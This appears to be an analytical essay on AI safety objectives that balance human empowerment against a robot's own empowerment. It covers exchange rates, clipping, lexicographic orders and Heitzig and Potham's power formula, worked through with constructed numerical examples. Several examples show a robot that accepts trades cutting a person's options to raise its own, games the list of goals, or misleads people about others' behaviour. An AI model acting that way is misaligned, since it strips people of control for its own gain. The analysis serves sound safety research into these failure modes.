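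A constructed argument gives a better result for an assistant that makes no errors and can always comply fully. If it complies, it gets the maximum from the four safety terms in every later round, so breaking a rule now can increase only its task utility, by at most 2Bα₅ per round. It will never break a rule if each violation lowers the weighted sum by more than 2Bα₅/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, α₄ has to be 100 times as large as in the one-round case, which a designer can arrange.

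### The gap for empowerment

Nayebi's terms don't include empowerment, but the reasoning carries over. If the designer wants to protect the human against any loss of d bits or more, and the robot's ceiling is C_R, the weights must satisfy

w_H × d > w_R × C_R

For the program that can write 100 tokens, C_R is 1,700 bits. Protecting 0.1 human bits, about 7 percent of the person's options, requires an exchange rate above 17,000. This rate is less extreme than it sounds, because a factor of 244 (1,700 bits divided by the person's ceiling of 6.97 bits) only converts between the two scales. The remaining factor of 70 is the value judgement, equivalent to weights of about 0.986 on the normalized human term and 0.014 on the normalized AI term.

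A risk of loss requires a higher exchange rate than a certain loss of the same size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 0.1 bits is an expected loss of 0.0001 bits, so the rate must be above 17 million. The table gives the minimum rates for three ceilings, assuming the program writes 100 tokens per second.

| What the program can write | Ceiling (bits) | Rate to prevent a certain loss of 0.1 bits | Rate to prevent a 1-in-1,000 risk of it |
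|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1,700 | 17,000 | 17 million |
| One minute of text | 102,000 | 1.02 million | 1.02 billion |
| One hour of text | 6.12 million | 61.2 million | 61.2 billion |

These rates rise further when the robot's gain outlasts the human loss. If the loss lasts one step and the gain is permanent, a shared discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the required rate by 100.

### When the ceiling grows

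At a rate of 17,000, the program can offset the loss of all 6.97 bits of the person's empowerment once it can write about 7,000 tokens, or 70 seconds of text. Someone would therefore have to reset the rate after every upgrade.

Nayebi lists a similar problem as a limitation, since the proofs assume fixed gaps, and suggests widening the gaps automatically when γ approaches 1 or uncertainty rises. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller on recorded data, first to reduce safety costs and then to earn reward. In the second phase, the weight on safety rises automatically whenever the total cost exceeds a set budget. However, this weight reacts to violations already in the data, while a weight gap is supposed to rule them out beforehand.

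A simpler solution is to freeze the robot's ceiling and clip its term. With an exchange rate above 17,000, the chosen plan then always leaves the human within 0.1 bits of the best available human outcome, however much hardware the robot acquires. This holds for any number of plans, even if the robot's unclipped gains have a heavy tail.

### Losses that are still for sale

Clipping doesn't protect the human against losses below the threshold. At a rate of 17,000, the program would take 0.09 bits from the person whenever it gained more than 1,530 bits itself. Suppose the program gains slightly more than that from a permission that lapses every night, while the person's loss is permanent. If the program considers each day separately, it will make the same trade every morning, and after 77 days the person will have almost nothing left. A program that also counted the loss on all later days would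 probably not make the trade.

The published workshop version of Nayebi's paper has two ways to deal with very small penalties. One is to round every side effect up to the next multiple of a fixed step. If this were applied to empowerment with a step of 0.1 bits, a loss of 0.001 bits would count as 0.1, so gains elsewhere in the sum could not outweigh any loss, however small. But nearly every plan reduces the human's empowerment by some tiny fraction of a bit, and the robot would treat that negligible loss as seriously as a loss of 0.1 bits. The other way is to ignore penalties up to a tolerance and count only the excess. Losses within the tolerance then carry no penalty, and a loss just above it still carries almost none.

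At any finite rate, the program would also accept some risk that the person loses all 6.97 bits. At a rate of 17,000, a 1.4 percent chance of that loss counts the same as a certain loss of 0.1 bits, so the program would accept a slightly smaller chance in exchange for its full 1,700 bits. At 17 million, it would accept a chance of about one in 70,000.

The "Safety First" axiom in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) ranks any plan with a positive probability of an unsafe outcome below every plan without one. An agent with such preferences needs two numbers for each plan, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward, and compares expected rewards only when the probabilities are equal. This standard is demanding if every real plan carries some risk, since the agent would give up any amount of reward to reduce that risk by one in a billion.

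In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) want this kind of absolute priority for shutdown instructions. It suits such instructions better than it suits empowerment, because a robot either obeys an instruction or doesn't. Many plans therefore tie on obedience, and other goals can decide between them. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) also lists yes-or-no objectives among the special cases in which ordinary weights can reproduce a strict order.

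A weighted sum approaches a strict, or lexicographic, order as the exchange rate rises, but no finite rate reproduces that order if the robot's term is unbounded. Bounding the term isn't always enough either. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) shows that large enough weights work for bounded whole-number costs, but that no weights work for continuous ones. Empowerment can be of either kind. In a deterministic world, any loss to a person with at most 125 outcomes is at least log₂(125/124) = 0.0116 bits, so a rate of about 147,000 reproduces the strict order if the robot's term is capped at 1,700. With noise, losses can be arbitrarily small, so no rate is high enough. Exact ties then almost never happen, which is why Salge and Polani found the strict order too sensitive, and Razzaq and colleagues treat values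 within a set tolerance as ties. With two objectives, the resulting error is no larger than the tolerance, but with three, as when transfer empowerment has its own rank, this method can discard the best plan and leave the lowest-ranked objective arbitrarily bad.

### Errors in the human term

High exchange rates also magnify errors. At a rate of 17,000, an error of 0.01 bits in the human's estimated empowerment has as much influence as 170 bits of the robot's empowerment. At 17 million, an error of 0.0001 bits has as much influence as everything the program could gain, so the robot's term would hardly ever affect the choice.

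Present-day estimates are much less accurate than that. Song and colleagues' method gave an average of −0.11 bits for one type of action by a language model, although the true value can't be negative. If estimates of human empowerment can be wrong by 0.11 bits in either direction, a rate of 17,000 guarantees only that the chosen plan is within 0.1 + 2 × 0.11 = 0.32 bits of the best one for the human, which could mean losing up to 20 percent of the person's options. Raising the rate to 17 million removes nearly all of the 0.1 bits but none of the 0.22 bits that come from estimation error. With estimates this poor, a designer who wants the higher rate might as well drop the robot's term.

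## A measure of power that limits what can be traded

A gap between the weights protects the human only while someone keeps the robot's term capped. A designer could instead change how the terms grow, so that each extra bit of empowerment adds less than the one before and the total never exceeds a fixed limit. Heitzig and Potham arrive at such a curve for a different problem, where a robot must weigh several people's power against each other. Their formula has no term for the robot, but one is easy to add.

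### Chances of attaining goals

Their measure starts from a list of goals that a person might have. Each goal is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they want. For every goal g, the robot estimates C_g, the chance that the person would attain g if they pursued it, discounted for delay. Individual power is then

I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which rewards reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Two goals that the person can attain with certainty give 1 bit. Four goals that each succeed half the time give 4 × (½)² = 1, or zero bits.

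The two buttons and two lamps show how this differs from channel capacity. When the wrong lamp lights one time in ten, the capacity is 0.53 bits and the individual power is log₂(2 × 0.9²) = 0.70 bits. When the lamps light at random, the capacity is zero and the individual power is −1 bit, which is worse than having a single guaranteed outcome. (Heitzig and Potham's full version rules out negative values by requiring that the current state always satisfies some goal on the list.)

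Capacity also assumes the best possible use of the available actions, while C_g depends on a model of how the person behaves. Suppose someone choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. With 19 options, they get what they want 53 percent of the time and have 2.4 bits of individual power. With 100 options, they get it 17 percent of the time and have 1.5 bits. A robot that maximized channel capacity would prefer the longer menu, because its capacity is 6.6 bits instead of 4.2. For similar reasons, Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to ask for confirmation when people sometimes give the wrong order, and they see no reason for a capacity maximizer to do so.

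### Adding up what people lack

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ, a positive number, sets the aversion to inequality. At ξ = 1, each person contributes one divided by their effective number of options. Someone with two options adds 0.5 to the sum and someone with 1,024 adds 0.001. A robot raises P by making this sum smaller, so it gains most by helping whoever has the least.

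The earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, gives examples of the exchange rates at ξ = 1. If the robot takes one option from a person who has k, where k is large, it can compensate by giving two more to someone else who has k, or five more to someone who has 2k.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of axioms. Two of them matter most for the exchange rate:

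- limited trade-off: for two equally powerful people, there is some loss to one that no gain to the other can make up for;
- disempowerment focus: adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged.

A plain weighted sum violates the first axiom, because at any fixed exchange rate a large enough finite gain to one person makes up for any loss to the other. It also violates the second, because one person with unlimited power would make the total infinite whatever happened to everyone else.

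A further axiom requires the ranking of situations to stay the same when every chance of attaining a goal shrinks by the same factor, which lowers everyone's power by the same number of bits. Together with more conventional axioms, this leaves three possible shapes for a person's contribution: a straight line, a curve that gets steeper, and a curve that flattens out below a ceiling. Limited trade-off requires a ceiling, which only the third shape, −2^(−ξI), has. Disempowerment focus would also rule out the other two.

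The axioms treat all people alike, so the designer doesn't need to choose a weight for each person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, which adds a user's and a bystander's empowerment with equal weights, notes that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, the designer chooses ξ instead of making that judgement.

### One person's last bit

Corollary 4.1 in Heitzig and Potham's paper works out what ξ protects. Suppose that k + 1 people have 1 bit each. Each contributes 2^(−ξ), so the sum is (k + 1)/2^ξ. The robot now takes one person's only bit and gives the other k people as much power as it likes. The first person's contribution rises to 2⁰ = 1, and the others still contribute a little, so the new sum is above 1. If the old sum was at most 1, the trade has made things worse. That is the case when

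k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

At ξ = 1, no gain to one other person can make up for the loss of someone's last bit. At ξ = 2, even gains to three others cannot. Protecting the last bit against gains to everyone else on Earth would take a ξ of about 33. The limit is sharp. At ξ = 1, gains to two others can be enough, because the old sum is 1.5 and the new one falls below that once both have more than 2 bits.

The guarantee at ξ = 1 holds only by a small margin. If the one beneficiary goes from 1 bit to 10, the sum rises from 1 to 1.001 and P falls by 0.0014 bits, which almost any small benefit elsewhere would outweigh. Heitzig and Potham's robot also maximizes only softly. With β at 5, it would make this trade 49.9 percent of the time in a single choice between trading and leaving things alone. At ξ = 2, P would fall by a full bit and the robot would make the trade 3 percent of the time, so ξ = 2 looks like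 the safer choice even for two people.

Welfare economists have studied the same curve as a way to judge incomes. In *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) ask how much income one person could be made to give up if another person's income could then grow without limit. For this curve, if the two start out equal, the amount is the same at every income level, as long as the person has that much to lose. Translated into bits, it is 1/ξ. If two people have 10 bits each, one could lose up to 1 bit at ξ = 1, which is half of their options, and up to half a bit at ξ = 2, which is 29 percent of their options.

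Fleurbaey and Zambrano's question could also help a designer choose ξ. When power is measured in options instead of bits, the formula has what economists call a constant relative inequality aversion of ξ + 1. In surveys they cite, the average value for income was 2.9 among a group of students and 3.27 in Ontario. If people felt about options as they do about income, which nobody has tested, ξ would be around 2. They conjecture that their question would produce higher values than the usual surveys do.

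### A robot on equal terms

In a constructed test, the formula includes a robot as if it were another person, with ξ = 1. The human starts with 10 bits of power and the robot with 1. A plan would raise the robot to 2 bits but reduce the human to 2.

| | Human's contribution | Robot's contribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 10 bits, robot 1 bit | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.501 |
| Human 2 bits, robot 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

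The sum falls, so the robot would carry out the plan, cutting the human's options from 1,024 to 4 to raise its own from 2 to 4. In a plain sum with weights of 0.99 for the human and 0.01 for the robot, one extra robot bit would have made up for the loss of only about a hundredth of a human bit.

The robot's growth can still offset only a limited loss of human power. Even if the robot's power grew without end, the human would have to keep at least 0.997 bits, because below that the human's contribution alone would exceed the original total of 0.501. Fleurbaey and Zambrano give the general rule for unequal starting points, which puts the human's floor slightly below the level at which the weaker party started. This floor gives the human little protection if the weaker party is a machine. A robot that starts out switched off has zero bits and contributes 1. Switching it on with more than 10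 bits would make up for the human losing all 10, because the formula treats the human and the robot identically and the result is slightly better than if they had swapped starting levels.

The problem is worse with several robots. If four robots each go from 1 bit to 2 while the human goes from 10 bits to zero, the sum drops from 2.001 to 2.000.

The same arithmetic applies between two people, where the result is at least arguable, since someone with 1,024 options might owe a great deal to someone with 2. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. That defence is about people, and gives no reason to reduce a human to 4 options for the sake of a machine that has 2.

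A small weight on the robot helps, but less than one might expect. With weights of 0.99 for the human and 0.01 for the robot inside the sum, the robot's second bit makes up for a human loss of 1.84 bits, from 1,024 options to 286. Unlimited robot growth could reduce the human to 7.37 bits, or 166 options. This is because multiplying the robot's contribution by 1/99 has the same effect as crediting the robot with another 6.6 bits. The robot then counts as having 7.6 bits, which is still less than the human's 10, so an extra bit for the robot still adds more to the sum than an extra bit for the human.

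To keep the human's loss within 0.1 bits however much the robot's power grows, the human's weight would have to be about 7,100 times the robot's. For a human with 20 bits, the ratio would have to be 7.3 million, and it doubles with each further bit.

### What a ceiling costs

Economists call a curve concave if each further unit adds less than the one before. Concavity alone isn't enough to protect anyone. Bits are already a concave function of the number of options, yet in a plain sum of bits, a large enough gain for the robot still outweighs the human's loss. Taking a second logarithm doesn't solve this. If both started at 10 bits, a robot maximizing log E_H + log E_R would still cut the human to 1 bit if doing so raised its own empowerment above 100 bits. Fleurbaey and Zambrano prove that a person keeps a guaranteed minimum above zero only if the curve has a low enough ceiling.

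With a ceiling, the robot's growth can add only a fixed amount to the score. Clipping the robot's term does the same more abruptly.

The cost is that the exchange rate no longer stays where the designer put it. For small changes, the number of robot bits that make up for one human bit is

(w_H / w_R) × 2^(ξ(I_R − I_H))

| Human's bits | Robot's bits | Rate with equal weights | Rate with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 |
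|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 99 |
| 1 | 10 | 512 | About 51,000 |
| 10 | 100 | About 10²⁷ | About 10²⁹ |

The exchange rate protects the human most when the human has little power and the robot has a lot, which is probably when people most need protection. The protection is weakest when the human has a lot of power and the robot has little, as might be the case when someone first switches the robot on.

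Only differences in power matter in a plain sum, but this measure also depends on the levels, so errors in measuring them matter a great deal. At ξ = 1, a robot that overestimates the human's power by 3 bits will give each human bit an eighth of the weight it should have. If a designer applied the curve to channel capacity, the useless 9-bit board of switches would cut the weight of the person's other bits by a factor of 512.

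One way round this is to bend only the robot's term. A constructed version is

w_H I_H − w_R 2^(−I_R)

With weights of 0.99 on the human and 0.01 on the robot, the robot's growth from zero to infinity adds at most 0.01 to the sum, which offsets a loss of about 0.01 human bits wherever the human starts. With several people, P could replace I_H, but the robot's growth could then offset a small fall in P even if one person loses a lot. For example, if two people have 1 bit and 10 bits, reducing the second person to 7.8 bits lowers P by only 0.01 at ξ = 1.

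Heitzig and Potham also mention the possibility of using long-term human power as a constraint. The robot would pursue some other objective, such as helping its current user, but could not take actions expected to reduce aggregate human power in the long run, however much power the robot would gain. They warn that some such constraints may be impossible to satisfy. They also say that P can be used to reason about the balance of power between humanity and AI, but they don't give a formula for that balance.

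### How individual power relates to empowerment

A designer who replaced the human's channel capacity with individual power would keep some of the protection that capacity gives. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that individual power sets a lower limit on empowerment if no course of events satisfies two goals at once and no goal is already attained at the start.

Their proof imagines an observer who doesn't know which of N equally likely goals a person has, and tries to guess it from what happens. If the person usually attains their goal, the observer usually guesses right, so the course of events must carry information about the goal. That information can only have got there through the person's actions, so it cannot exceed the capacity of the channel from those actions. The lower limit is

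log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^I/N

Here e is an upper limit on how often the observer guesses wrong, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If e is so high that guessing at random would do better, the guaranteed minimum empowerment is zero. For the lamps with a 10 percent error rate, I is 0.70 bits and e is 0.19, which guarantees at least 0.30 bits of empowerment, while the true value is 0.53 bits.

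The board of switches shows that nothing similar holds in the other direction. Even without such traps, the measures often disagree. In the random one-step situations that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated, every outcome was a possible goal, but the guaranteed minimum averaged only 0.274 bits, less than half of the average empowerment. That minimum ranks the situations in the same order as individual power does, and its rank correlation with empowerment was 0.58. Two robots that chose states by different measures would therefore often prefer different ones.

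### Goals, people and who is on the list

The advantage over channel capacity comes from the list of goals, so it depends on who writes the list. Heitzig and Potham point out that a list may contain many variants of one goal and only one of another, and that someone could manipulate it. In an appendix, they suggest avoiding the choice by making every possible state of the world a goal. But that would bring back the problem with the switches, because every configuration of the board would count as a goal. The board would then give the person 6 bits and the four rooms only 2.3, so the robot would choose the board again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximizing individual power can game the choice of goals, and say they study a fix in a companion manuscript.

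The measure also depends on the robot's model of human behaviour. The person in the earlier example is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other. If the robot believes that the factor is 150, it will offer 149 options and calculate that the person has 5.2 bits. The person will actually have 1.1 bits, less than half of what the shorter menu would have given them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' lower limit has the same weakness, since it applies to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

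Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might mislead people about how others will behave when accurate beliefs would leave everyone less able to attain their goals. To discourage this, they suggest penalizing the gap between people's beliefs and the robot's own model.

Finally, somebody has to decide whose power the sum includes. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties with population ethics and with identifying who counts as human. Their formula assumes a fixed group of people, and a constructed example suggests why this matters. If two people have 1 bit each, P is zero at ξ = 1. If one dies and stays in the sum with zero bits, P falls to −0.58. If the robot instead drops the dead person from the sum, P rises to 1, so the death counts as an improvement. Wrongly adding members to the sum is also dangerous. If the robot misclassified four weak AI systems as people, giving each of them a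 second bit would be enough to justify taking all 10 bits from a real person.
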